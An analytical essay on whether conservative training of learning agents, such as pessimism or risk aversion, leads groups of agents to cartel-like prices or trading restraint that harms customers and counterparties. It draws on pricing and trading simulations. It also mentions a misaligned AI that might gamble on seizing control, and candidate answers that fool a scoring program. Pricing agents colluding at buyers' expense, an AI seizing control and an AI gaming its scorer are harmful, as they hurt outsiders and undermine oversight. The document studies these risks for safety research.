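# When conservative training makes agents collectively harmful to outsiders

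## Conservative training, group equilibria and the people outside them

Conservative training is any way of training an AI agent that makes it avoid actions with uncertain, variable or bad outcomes. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions to earn a numerical reward. Researchers mostly propose such training to make a single agent safer, but agents often act among other agents, and caution may work differently in a group. For example, two shops might sell similar goods, each with a pricing program that its owner trained to avoid losses. Undercutting the other shop is a gamble, since it could win customers or start a price war. If both programs learn to avoid undercutting, prices stay up and both shops do well, but their customers pay more.

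Customers are the most obvious outsiders at risk, but it is far from clear that cautious training would harm them. Much of the evidence comes from agents that became cautious by accident, because they stopped experimenting before they had properly tried every alternative. This evidence can show what happens to a market when nobody tries a price cut, but on its own it can't show that a designer's safety method would have the same effect.

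### Three forms of caution

Pessimism means valuing an action near the low end of what the data allow. Say a shop has charged $10 on a thousand days and earned about $5,000 a day, give or take $100. It has charged $7.50 on only two days, which averaged $6,000, give or take $2,000. A pessimistic program compares the low ends, $4,900 and $4,000, and keeps charging $10. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of how agents learn from fixed records, states the rule as choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound. The opposite principle, optimism, leads an agent to try actions it knows little about.

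The safety argument for pessimism is that an agent knows least about the actions it has tried least. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that collects the most probable accounts of how the world works until they cover, say, 95% of its belief. It scores each plan by the worst result that any of those accounts predicts, and follows the plan with the best score. Under an assumption about the range of accounts the agent considers, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before, so nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance. But the theorem also covers welcome new events, such as a first price cut. Because the agent explores so little, they give it a mentor, a person or trusted program that sometimes acts in its place and can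 still do new things.

A more practical version works on language models. A model can write hundreds of candidate answers and leave a scoring program to pick the best, but with enough candidates the winner is often an oddity that fools the scorer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract from each score an amount that grows with how unusual the answer looks. With 512 candidates per problem on a set of school mathematics questions, ordinary selection got 71.5% right and the pessimistic version 81.1%. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted range of actions, guard against the same failure by another route.)

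Risk aversion is a preference for a steadier payoff over a more variable one with the same or a somewhat higher average. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The proposal responds to the worry that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might gamble on seizing control if it had little to lose. With the degree of risk aversion in the essay's running example, such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe, so a small wage would buy its cooperation.

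In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make four language models risk-averse. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with a formula for the intended degree of caution, and trained the models to behave as if they were always given that description. Even with this deliberate training, the degree of caution was hard to control. The models became more risk-averse, but some changed much more than others, and one was too cautious on every gamble close to the intended point of indifference.

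An outcome penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's reward when a listed bad outcome occurs. For example, a delivery robot might earn one point per parcel and lose 100 per collision. A count of parcels ignores the people in the robot's path, and the penalty makes the reward account for them. It doesn't guarantee their safety, because the robot still gains on average if it accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision, an expected loss of 0.1 points, to deliver one more parcel. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a stricter method that measures bad outcomes separately from reward and requires the agent to keep each measure under a set limit. Both methods cover only the outcomes someone has listed, so if a shop lists only its own losses, neither accounts for harm to its customers.

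### The pricing table

Each shop can charge a high price or a low one. The table gives their daily profits in thousands of dollars, with shop A's first.

| | Shop B charges high | Shop B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges high** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **Shop A charges low** | 6, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |

A earns more by charging the low price, whether B charges high (6 against 5) or low (4.5 against 3). The same is true for B, so both shops charge low. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither shop can gain by changing only its own price. Both would earn more if both charged high, but then each could gain by undercutting the other.

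The table leaves out the buyers. Suppose the high price is $10, the low price is $7.50, and the goods cost the shops nothing. The profits then match daily sales of 500 units per shop when both charge the high price and 600 when both charge the low one. When both shops switch from the low price to the high one, their combined profit rises by $1,000 a day. The 1,000 customers who still buy each pay $2.50 more, or $2,500 in total, and another 200 go without, so customers lose at least two and a half times what the shops gain.

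These customers are outsiders, people who are affected by the agents but whose losses don't count in any agent's rewards or penalties. Economists would call their loss an externality. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) says an externality arises when an agent acts for private benefit without paying for the harm it does to others, especially to people who had no part in the decision. Its standard examples are pollution and overfishing. In the pricing table the omission is worse than usual, because each extra dollar a customer pays counts as a gain in a shop's reward.

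A shop that loses sales to its rival is not an outsider, because the loss lowers its own program's reward. Agents can also do badly without harming anyone else. When both shops charge low prices, they earn less than they could, and customers benefit. Two cautious delivery robots that wait for each other at a doorway waste their own time, but they harm outsiders only if someone else needs to get through. A group's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that it harms outsiders, and doing well is no evidence that outsiders are unharmed.

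Caution can lead a shop to charge either a high or a low price in this game. A shop that knows the whole table and judges each price by its worst result will charge low, because its worst profit is then 4.5 instead of 3. Profits also vary less at the low price, by 1.5 instead of 2. But a pessimistic shop with a long record of high prices and almost no record of low ones will charge high, as in the earlier example. Whether caution keeps prices up seems to depend heavily on what the agent is cautious about and what it has already tried.

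### Measuring how far prices have risen

Real markets offer more than two prices, so researchers need a scale. One end of it is the competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium of a single round of play. The other is the cartel benchmark, the joint action that maximises the agents' combined profit. The profit index places an outcome between them:

profit index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

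Here "profit" means the average profit per firm. In the table, the competitive profit is 4.5 and the cartel profit is 5, so two shops that both charge high half the time and both charge low half the time average 4.75 and score 0.5. If one shop charges high and the other undercuts it, they average 4.5 and score 0, even though some customers pay $10. An index based on prices would give a different number.

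The table shows price competition, or Bertrand competition, in which each firm sets a price and sells whatever buyers demand at that price. In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Restraint then means producing less, which still raises the price buyers pay.

There is some evidence that competing pricing programs harm outsiders in practice, in this case customers. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change where a station had no local competitor. This evidence concerns pricing software in general and does not show whether caution played any part.

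### How an agent learns a price, and stops learning

Most of the simulations in this field use an old and simple method called Q-learning. The agent observes a state, such as yesterday's two prices, and takes an action, such as today's price. It then receives a reward, here the day's profit. Its policy is the rule that takes it from states to actions. To find a good policy it keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, its estimate of the long-run profit from taking that action there, and corrects the estimate after each try:

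new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the action and r the reward that followed. The last term is the best estimate available in the next state, s′, and δ is the weight the agent puts on the future. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The update changes only the table entry for the action the agent just took in state s.

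The agent must therefore explore by sometimes taking an action that does not look best. A common scheme starts with random choices and gradually makes them rarer, until the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used this scheme for two sellers with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round. Each seller had 3,375 estimates to learn, and at mid-range settings a pair needed about 850,000 rounds before their strategies stopped changing.

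If exploration stops too early, two shops can get stuck at high prices without planning to. Suppose both shops have a learning rate of 0.15, no memory and no concern for the future, and both start with an estimate of 5 for the high price and 5.1 for the low one. They charge low twice, earning 4.5 each time, and their estimates for the low price fall to 5.01 and then 4.93. The high price now looks better, so both switch to it, earn exactly the 5 they expected, and stay. Undercutting would now bring in 6, but neither shop will find out, because its estimate of 4.93 comes from when its rival was also charging low. One random price cut would raise that estimate to about 5.09 and start the undercutting again.

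These shops act as if a price cut were a bad risk, though nobody trained them to be cautious. They are in a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines this as a state in which each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about what would happen after an untried move may be wrong. A player might therefore gain a good deal by changing its move alone, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium, but it will never see evidence of this.

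### High prices with and without enforcement

Prices can also stay high because cutting them would actually reduce a shop's total profit. Suppose the shops play every day, and B responds to any price cut by charging the low price permanently. Shop A gains 1 on the day it cuts and loses 0.5 on each day after, since both shops then earn 4.5 instead of 5. If A gives each day's profit 95% as much weight as the previous day's, the later losses total 9.5. Three days of retaliation would be enough to make the cut unprofitable, but two would not.

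This is enforced collusion, an outcome well above the competitive benchmark that lasts because rivals punish any agent that deviates. "Cartel-like outcome" is the broader term for any result well above that benchmark, whatever sustains it. Usage varies. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" whenever learning algorithms reach an outcome above the one-round equilibrium without being instructed to. Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for cases with a scheme of reward and punishment, and point out that without one, high prices may reflect a failure to optimise. They cite simulations of quantity competition by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning agents cut output below the equilibrium level. The cut was even larger when the agents had no memory and no concern for the future, so punishment could not have deterred them.

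Calvano and colleagues believed that their own agents did punish price cuts. The profit index ran from 0.7 to 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings, price cuts set off a temporary price war, and agents without memory earned little more than competitive profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and again found high prices, at about 0.67 on an index based on prices instead of profits. In 92% of pairs a one-round price cut was unprofitable, as the earlier work had reported. But they also computed each agent's best possible plan against its actual rival, and that plan earned 17.5% more on average than what the agent was doing. The threat of a price war deterred only the simplest price cuts. They suggest self-confirming equilibrium as the natural description, though they call this an interpretation,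 not a theorem.

Buyers pay the same high price in either case. The difference matters for the remedy, and for how much blame caution deserves.

### Four views

One view is that cautious agents make groups safer, because each avoids extreme or untested moves and guards against surprises from the others. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some collaborative games, agents contribute more to the shared goal as they become more averse to the risk in their partners' behaviour. A contrary view, which draws on a trading simulation by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji, is that caution makes agents compete less, which harms outsiders. Others argue that flawed learning or the threat of punishment, not caution, keeps prices high. Critics of impact penalties, which penalise an agent for changing the world from some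 baseline, object that if prices are already high in the baseline, a price cut counts as an impact but the buyers' continuing loss does not.

Experiments can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If prices fall when a designer removes the caution without changing the data or the rivals, caution was keeping them high. If they fall when the agents explore for longer, the cause was inadequate learning. If they fall only when rivals lose the memory they need to retaliate, the cause was punishment.

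## The case that cautious agents make groups safer

Supporters of caution can argue that an agent that avoids untested actions is less likely to cause a disaster, whatever other agents are present. They can also argue that an agent that allows for other agents' mistakes may work better with them and so benefit the whole group. The evidence for the first claim is a theorem about one agent, while the evidence for the second includes experiments with several.

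### One pessimistic agent and its mentor

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter avoids causing unprecedented events because it judges each plan by its worst case across several accounts of how the world works. Suppose a chemical plant has never released gas over a town. One false account makes the same predictions as the true one until the gas escapes, then predicts zero reward forever, so the agent's observations so far fit both equally well. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps the false account among those it checks, and any plan that would release the gas has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another plan, or leaves the decision to its mentor if every plan scores zero.

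The less weight w the agent gave the twin at the start, the more pessimistic it has to be. If the accounts it checks must cover a share β of its belief, the chance that it ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is 0.001, a β of 95% gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing, and lowering the bound to 5% requires a β of 99.995%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could make every decision at first, so that the agent would discard many wrong accounts and put more weight on the rest.

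The mentor also helps the agent improve. At each step, the agent randomly draws one account of the world and one guess about the mentor's habits from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate beats the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between two actions and one earns twice as much reward, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time. But these performance results put no limit on how long the agent takes to get there, and the general version of the agent needs far too much computation to build.

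All of this concerns one agent and treats any others as part of its surroundings. Extending the theorem to a group by adding up the agents' separate chances of failure has at least two problems. First, each agent would need an account that correctly predicts the others while they are predicting it. Second, the theorem covers only events that one agent brings about by its own next action, not harm that several agents cause together. For example, ten delivery vans could each stop at the kerb, as each has done a hundred times, and together block an ambulance.

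The choice of mentor matters too. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action its mentor would never take. If the mentor is a sales manager who would never start a price war, it seems the agent won't start one either.

### Allowing for other agents' mistakes

A separate line of work makes agents cautious about one another. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) starts with two cars stuck behind slow tractors. If both stay in lane, each earns 5. If only one overtakes, it earns 20 and the other earns nothing. If both overtake, each loses 50. Overtaking has the higher average payoff when the other car is very likely to stay in its lane.

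Their risk-averse agent takes its average payoff and subtracts γ times the variance that the other agent's behaviour causes. With a 1% chance of mistakes, overtaking has an average payoff of about 20 and a variance of 47.6, while staying has an average payoff of about 5 and a variance of 0.32. The agent therefore prefers staying once γ exceeds roughly a third. They prove that an equilibrium between such agents exists in every game with finitely many players and actions.

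They then trained cars in a driving simulation of the same situation. In 50 test runs, the risk-averse cars crashed 5.5 times on average and reached their destination about 46 times, against 38.5 crashes and 11.5 arrivals for the best of five other training methods. (The risk-averse cars' figures add up to more than 50, which suggests a small error in one of them.) The risk-averse cars waited for the oncoming lane to clear, while cars trained towards an ordinary Nash equilibrium pulled out at once. Having about one-seventh as many crashes is a big improvement, but the comparison is weak because even the best of the other cars crashed in about three runs out of four.

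Caution was a disadvantage in another of their experiments, a stag hunt, in which two agents can catch a stag together or gather plants alone. Hunting earns a higher reward if both take part, but the stag gores an agent that hunts alone. Agents from the other training methods caught between 26 and 29 stags on average, while the risk-averse agents caught about 0.5 and gathered 20 plants. The stag still gored the risk-averse agents 5.7 times, within the range of 2.8 to 6.8 for the other methods. Their caution helped mainly with unfamiliar partners. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of agent, those trained towards a Nash equilibrium kept hunting alone and got gored, while the risk-averse ones stayed safe.

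This variance-based equilibrium is hard to compute in general games, according to *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). In *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025) found a more practical version. They gave each agent an imagined adversary that distorts the other players' behaviour, and added some randomness to the agents' choices. If the randomness and risk aversion satisfy a condition that does not depend on the payoffs, learning algorithms can find the equilibrium in any finite game. With settings in that range, the model reproduced people's average play in 13 two-player games to within 1%.

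### Why caution can increase cooperation

Qu and colleagues apply this idea, which they call strategic risk aversion, to agents with a common goal. Each agent receives the same shared reward and pays a private cost for its own effort. It values its strategy x, when its partner plays y, as follows:

cautious value of x = minimum over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, y)]

Here p is an imagined strategy for the partner, and U is the agent's ordinary average payoff if the partner plays p. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from y, the partner's actual strategy. The imagined adversary chooses the p that makes the total smallest, so it can make the partner worse, but the KL term penalizes departures from y. The parameter τ sets the degree of risk aversion. When τ is near zero, the adversary can barely change the partner's strategy, and when τ is very large, the agent prepares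 for almost the worst possible partner.

Suppose two agents each earn a reward of 1 if at least one of them contributes to a task, and contributing reduces an agent's reward by 0.4. If the partner contributes nine times out of ten, doing nothing earns 0.9 on average and contributing always earns 0.6, so an ordinary agent free-rides. But with τ at 5, the imagined partner contributes only about 6% of the time. The cautious value of doing nothing falls to 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the cautious agent contributes.

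Qu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for symmetric games with two players and finitely many actions. They measure free-riding by the gap between the two players' effort costs, and show that no equilibrium has a gap larger than δ once risk aversion τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the payoffs and the amount of randomness. Halving the maximum gap δ therefore takes four times as much risk aversion. Equal effort could mean that both agents do equally little, but in their example, which uses the payoffs above, both contribute more as τ rises.

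The paper's other theorem shows that the expected shared reward rises with risk aversion in games where efforts add up and the shared reward and private penalties are quadratic. It holds as long as τ is small enough for the equilibrium to exist. In the paper's example, two robots push an object towards a target and need a total force of a. The shared reward is minus half the squared shortfall, and each robot's private penalty is half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each pushes with a force of a/3, so the object stops short. A risk-averse robot allows for a partner that pushes less than expected, and pushes harder to compensate.

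The paper's main text gives each robot's mean effort as a/(3 − τε), where ε sets the amount of randomness, but the appendix calculation gives a/(3 − τε/2). The main-text formula can't be right, because the robots would overshoot the target once τε passed 1, and the shared reward would then fall, contrary to the theorem. The table uses the corrected formula with a = 1 and leaves out a constant loss from randomness.

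| τε | Force per robot | Shared reward | Private cost | Payoff per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.056 | 0.056 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.020 | 0.080 | −0.100 |
| close to 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The payoff is highest at τε = 1, where each robot pushes as hard as is best for the pair. After that, the object is already close to the target, so extra force adds little to the shared reward while each robot's own penalty for using it keeps rising. Beyond a τε of about 1.7, the robots are worse off than with no risk aversion at all, even though Qu and colleagues call their results "free-lunch" theorems.

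### Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Qu and colleagues trained larger systems by having each agent practise against an adversary that learns alongside it and is penalised for straying from the real partner's behaviour. They compared this with a standard method that has no adversary, then paired agents from separate training runs.

In one test, a small kitchen game, two agents share a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each loses 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. The researchers trained at least 30 agents with each method. Standard training always produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and relied on the other's work. Such a pair can do well, but two idle agents from different pairs achieve very little together. With strategic risk aversion, both agents worked, received more reward, and did about as well with strangers as with their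 training partners.

The results were more mixed elsewhere. In a game of tag, where two chasers try to catch a runner, risk-averse chasers did slightly worse than ordinary ones in training but better with a new partner or runner. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, four risk-averse players also did better with unfamiliar partners.

The language model experiment used school mathematics problems. Two models answered each problem separately, read both answers, and revised their own over two further rounds. A problem counted as solved only if both models finished with the right answer. Training for strategic risk aversion raised the share of problems solved in all six pairings of different models, by 3% to 19% in relative terms. The biggest gain was from 71.1% to 84.8%. When the partner was a weak model without this training, the trained model's own accuracy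 also rose, in the best case from 55.2% to 63.2%.

Before any debate, the models answered about as accurately under either method, which suggests that they had become better at handling a partner's mistakes, not at mathematics. The models were very small, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help today's strongest models.

### Who is missing from the payoffs

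These results show that caution can help the players, but they don't measure gains or losses for anyone else. In the game of tag, for example, the chasers earn a point whenever they catch the runner, and their training gives no weight to the runner's interests. Caution made the chasers better at catching runners they had never met, so they cooperated better but left the runners worse off.

The free-riding theorem could apply to a cartel. Suppose two oil producers each gain 1 from a high price, which lasts if at least one of them holds back output, and holding back costs a producer 0.4 in lost sales. These are the same payoffs as in the contribution game, so strategic risk aversion should make both producers hold back more, at their buyers' expense. This is an inference from the theorem, and it assumes that the shared reward is separate from the private cost, which is rarely true in real markets.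 For example, a producer that sells more gains more from a high price.

Most sellers have no common reward, so neither theorem applies to them directly, but there is some evidence that the effect can occur without one. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, studied agents that prepare for the worst behaviour within a set distance of what the others actually do. In their experiments with firms in quantity competition, this caution raised every firm's payoff, an effect they call "coordination via robustification", but the payoffs did not include the buyers.

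A simple example illustrates how much buyers might lose. Two firms have no costs, and the price is $12 minus $1 for every unit they produce between them. In the ordinary equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If each instead chooses its output as if the other will produce 3 units more than it does, both produce 3 units and the price rises to $6. Each then earns $18, as much as they would as a cartel, though neither has threatened the other or agreed to anything. The difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay falls by $14, while the firms together gain $4.

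Price competition can work differently. In the earlier pricing table, a shop earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, so caution about what the rival might do leaves prices low. Sellers who are averse to swings in demand are a separate case. Strategic risk aversion therefore doesn't harm buyers in general, but it doesn't protect them either.

### Why the roads may be different

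Supporters can reply that caution in driving also benefits outsiders. A car that waits for a gap before overtaking protects the people in the oncoming lane, even if its reward doesn't account for them. Lanzetti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car approaches a family waiting to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. A collision at full speed carries a penalty of 50 for the car and 100 for the family.

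In one ordinary equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, which is dangerous if the family crosses by mistake. With a moderate amount of caution on both sides, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. Slowing reduces the car's payoff only slightly, and once 3% of families cross anyway, the car's average payoff is higher if it slows than if it keeps its speed.

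The car slows down because it would lose 50 in a collision. The family benefits from this precaution even though its own loss of 100 is not part of the car's payoff. I think this is the strongest part of the reply, but it doesn't apply to markets, because the outcome sellers most want to avoid is a price war, which benefits buyers.

Too much caution can hurt people on the roads as well. If the car and the family prepare for still worse behaviour, the car stops and the family keeps waiting. One stopped car holds up the traffic behind it, and many driverless cars stopped at once during a blackout in San Francisco.

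## The case that caution restrains rivalry and outsiders pay

Competing in a market often means taking risks that benefit outsiders, such as cutting prices. If cautious agents all avoid such risks, they earn more at outsiders' expense, and their results give them no reason to change.

The best evidence for this view comes from finance. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which learning programs trade on private information. In noisy markets the programs became cautious because of how they learned, not because anyone trained them to be cautious, and their profits rose well above the competitive benchmark.

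### How the market works

In each round, everyone trades a new asset, such as an option about to expire. It pays out its value at the end of the round. The model has no currency, but expressed in dollars, this value averages $1, with a standard deviation of $1.

Two informed traders know the asset's value in advance, as a hedge fund with good research might, and each decides how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, for example because they need cash. A third group, contrarian investors, ignores news about the asset and looks only at its price, buying below $1 and selling above it. Dou and colleagues call them information-insensitive investors. They include small investors who follow price charts and pension funds that buy more protection when it is cheap.

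Finally, a market maker sets the price. It sees the total of the informed and noise orders but can't tell them apart. It wants to set a price close to the asset's true value, and it also wants to avoid ending up with a large position of its own. In the paper's main setup there are many contrarian investors, and the market maker cares mostly about its position. It therefore moves the price until the contrarian investors take the other side of everyone else's orders. To a close approximation:

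price = 1 + (informed orders + noise orders) / 500

Suppose the asset will be worth $2. At the cartel benchmark, the informed traders buy 125 units each, the price rises to $1.50, and each earns 50 cents a unit, or $62.50. At the competitive benchmark, each buys about 167 units, the price rises to $1.67, and each earns $55.56. The table gives the average profits for these two orders, with trader A's first.

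| | B buys 125 | B buys 167 |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys 125** | 62.50, 62.50 | 52.08, 69.44 |
| **A buys 167** | 69.44, 52.08 | 55.56, 55.56 |

The incentives are the same as in the pricing table, with a larger order taking the place of a price cut. A larger order moves the price closer to the asset's true value, so the people who sell to the informed traders lose less.

Larger orders are also riskier, because noise traders can move the price after the informed traders have committed to their orders. If the price moves 20 cents against a trader, the trader loses $25 on an order of 125 units and $33 on an order of 167. Moves of this size are typical in the paper's high-noise market. The larger order earns only about $3.50 to $7 more on average, and that gain is easy to miss among swings several times as big.

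### How bad luck removes a good order

The informed traders use Q-learning to estimate what each order earns. A simplified example shows how these estimates can go wrong. It uses only the two orders in the table, a learning rate of 0.1 and traders that ignore future profits.

Suppose both traders place large orders, and A correctly estimates that a large order earns $55.56 and a small one $52.08. Noise traders then push the price 20 cents against A twice in a row. A earns $22.22 each time, its estimate for the large order falls to $49.22, and it switches to the small order. If B has similar bad luck, both traders place small orders and each earn $62.50. A large order would now earn A $69.44, but A's estimate for it is still $49.22. A will place one again only if it does so at random, which becomes rarer over time, or if its estimate for the small order falls below $49.22.

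Two lucky results would raise A's estimate for the large order to $61.89, but A would then keep placing the order, and ordinary results would soon bring the estimate back down. A trader who underestimates the order stops placing it, so no new results correct the estimate.

Over-pruning bias is a learner's tendency to drop a good but variable action after bad luck and never retry it. It affects large orders most because noise makes their results vary more. The traders end up acting as if they disliked risk, although their reward is only profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

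A long history of trials protects less than one might expect, because the learning rate never falls. At the paper's usual rate of 0.01, the latest 500 results for an order in a given situation make up more than 99% of its estimate, however many came before.

### An equilibrium at any noise level

Dou and colleagues also prove that mistaken estimates can keep profits high at any level of noise. Their proposition uses an experience-based equilibrium, which is closely related to the self-confirming equilibrium and also allows estimates to be wrong about orders the traders never place. If all the informed traders undervalue large orders, any degree of restraint from a full cartel to just short of full competition can persist, however many contrarian investors there are.

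In one special case, the error is exactly an exaggerated aversion to noise. Suppose a trader buys χ units for every dollar by which the asset's value exceeds $1, and sells in the same proportion when the value is lower. It judges this strategy as follows:

perceived value = true average profit − (ς/2) × χ² × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise orders, and ς sets the strength of the exaggerated aversion. Because χ is squared, doubling the size of the orders quadruples the imagined cost. Little aversion is needed for two traders to behave exactly like a cartel. In the main setup, they do so if the imagined cost of the cartel strategy is a quarter of its true profit.

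I think this special case best links accidental and deliberate caution. A designer could subtract the same amount from each trader's reward on purpose, and the traders would choose the same orders. They would then be in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so further learning would not make them compete. But Dou and colleagues did not run this experiment, and risk aversion may have a different effect on sellers who set prices.

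The proposition shows that a cartel-like equilibrium can exist, but not that learning leads to one. Traders with different mistaken beliefs could equally get stuck placing orders that are too large, which would benefit everyone else. Only the simulations can show whether traders' errors tend to make their orders too small or too large.

### What the simulations found

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. Each informed trader chose from 15 order sizes and remembered the previous round's price and asset value. A session ended when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. Noise typically moved the price by 0.02 cents in the low-noise market and by 20 cents in the high-noise one.

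With low noise, the profit index was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive benchmark. A perfect cartel would have earned only 12.5% more than that benchmark, so a high index here corresponds to a fairly small gain. The index was about 0.7 with high noise and lower at intermediate levels, where neither mechanism behind these results worked well.

In the low-noise market, the mechanism was close to enforced collusion. The researchers disturbed the price with an unexpected order. When this order was 0.25% of a typical informed order, the traders ignored it. When it was between 2.5% and 15%, both raised their orders in the next round by similar amounts each time, and lost money as a result. When the researchers removed the previous round's price from the traders' memory, the traders could no longer learn to punish each other, and the index fell to zero.

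In the high-noise market, by contrast, the rival didn't react when the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order for a single round. That trader earned more and its rival earned less, yet the trader went straight back to its smaller order. It had been passing up extra profit that it could have taken without punishment, which fits over-pruning but not enforced collusion. Changing the weight the traders put on future profits also made little difference, as one would expect if no threat was holding them back.

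The index of 0.7 in that market is weaker evidence than it looks. The 15 order sizes ran only from just below the cartel order to just above the competitive one. If the asset was worth $2, for instance, a trader had to buy between 121 and 171 units. Two traders choosing at random from this range would score about 0.68, so a score of 0.7 could mean that noise kept the traders in that market from learning much.

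### Hasty and careful learners

Changing the learning rate gives better evidence. In a March 2025 draft of the paper, Dou and colleagues report a high-noise index of about 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.001, 0.7 at 0.01 and 0.8 at 0.1. The lowest score is far below what random choice would produce and the highest is above it, so faster learning does seem to push traders towards small orders. How quickly the traders stopped exploring had little effect.

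The two-order example suggests why the learning rate matters so much. If a trader keeps placing large orders in the high-noise market, its estimate of the profit from these orders will typically be off by about 75 cents at a learning rate of 0.001, $2.40 at 0.01 and $7.60 at 0.1. When its rival also places large orders, the true advantage of large orders is about $3.50. At the highest rate, the typical error is therefore more than twice the advantage the trader is trying to detect.

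In most runs both traders had the same settings, but the March draft also covers traders with different learning rates. The table gives each trader's profit index in the high-noise market, with trader A's first. "Careful" means a learning rate of 0.001 and "hasty" means 0.1.

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.1 |
| **A hasty** | 0.1, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.8 |

A careful trader facing a hasty one earns more than its share of a cartel's profits, because it places large orders while its rival holds back. Most of its gain comes from that rival, so outsiders benefit only modestly. The average index falls from 0.8 to 0.65 when one trader becomes careful, and drops to 0.2 only when both are.

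Careful learning earns more whatever the rival does, so firms seem to have good reason to upgrade their programs. Dou and colleagues think they may not, because rivals would upgrade in response until nobody made much profit. In a further experiment, programs that could choose their own learning rates settled on high ones. This is less convincing as a prediction about firms, because the owner of a trading program doesn't have to discover the benefit of an upgrade by trial and error, and the first firm to upgrade would profit until its rivals caught up.

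### Who pays

The informed traders' profits come entirely from other people's losses, and the market maker roughly breaks even. The table gives the average result per round for each group. In the extreme-noise market, noise orders typically move the price by 50 cents.

| Market | Both informed traders | Contrarian investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | +108 | −108 | about 0 |
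| High noise | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| Extreme noise | +109 | +16 | −125 |

The introduction to the March draft says that over-pruning traders profit at the expense of noise traders. But at the standard high-noise setting, contrarian investors lose more than four times as much as noise traders do. Noise traders bear most of the losses only when noise is extreme or contrarian investors are few.

Most of these losses would also occur under full competition, because people who trade against someone better informed tend to lose. The informed traders would make about 98 between them at the competitive benchmark, so their restraint accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

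Contrarian investors pay almost all of that extra amount in all three markets. Noise traders lose the same amount whether or not the informed traders compete, because their losses come from their own orders moving the price against them. Under the pricing rule above, that loss is the variance of their orders divided by 500, which is 20 in the high-noise market and 125 in the extreme one. Contrarian investors make money in the extreme market, but the informed traders' restraint reduces their gain from about 27 to 16.

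Noise traders pay for restraint when contrarian investors are so scarce that the price depends mainly on the market maker's guess about the asset's value. With no contrarian investors, noise traders would bear the whole cost, and a two-trader cartel would take about 6% more from them than two competitors would.

Restraint also makes prices less accurate, which could affect people who never trade the asset but rely on its price. Dou and colleagues measure three aspects of this:

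- Price informativeness is the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders.
- Mispricing is the gap between the asset's value and its average price given that value.
- Liquidity is higher when a noise order has less effect on the position the market maker has to take.

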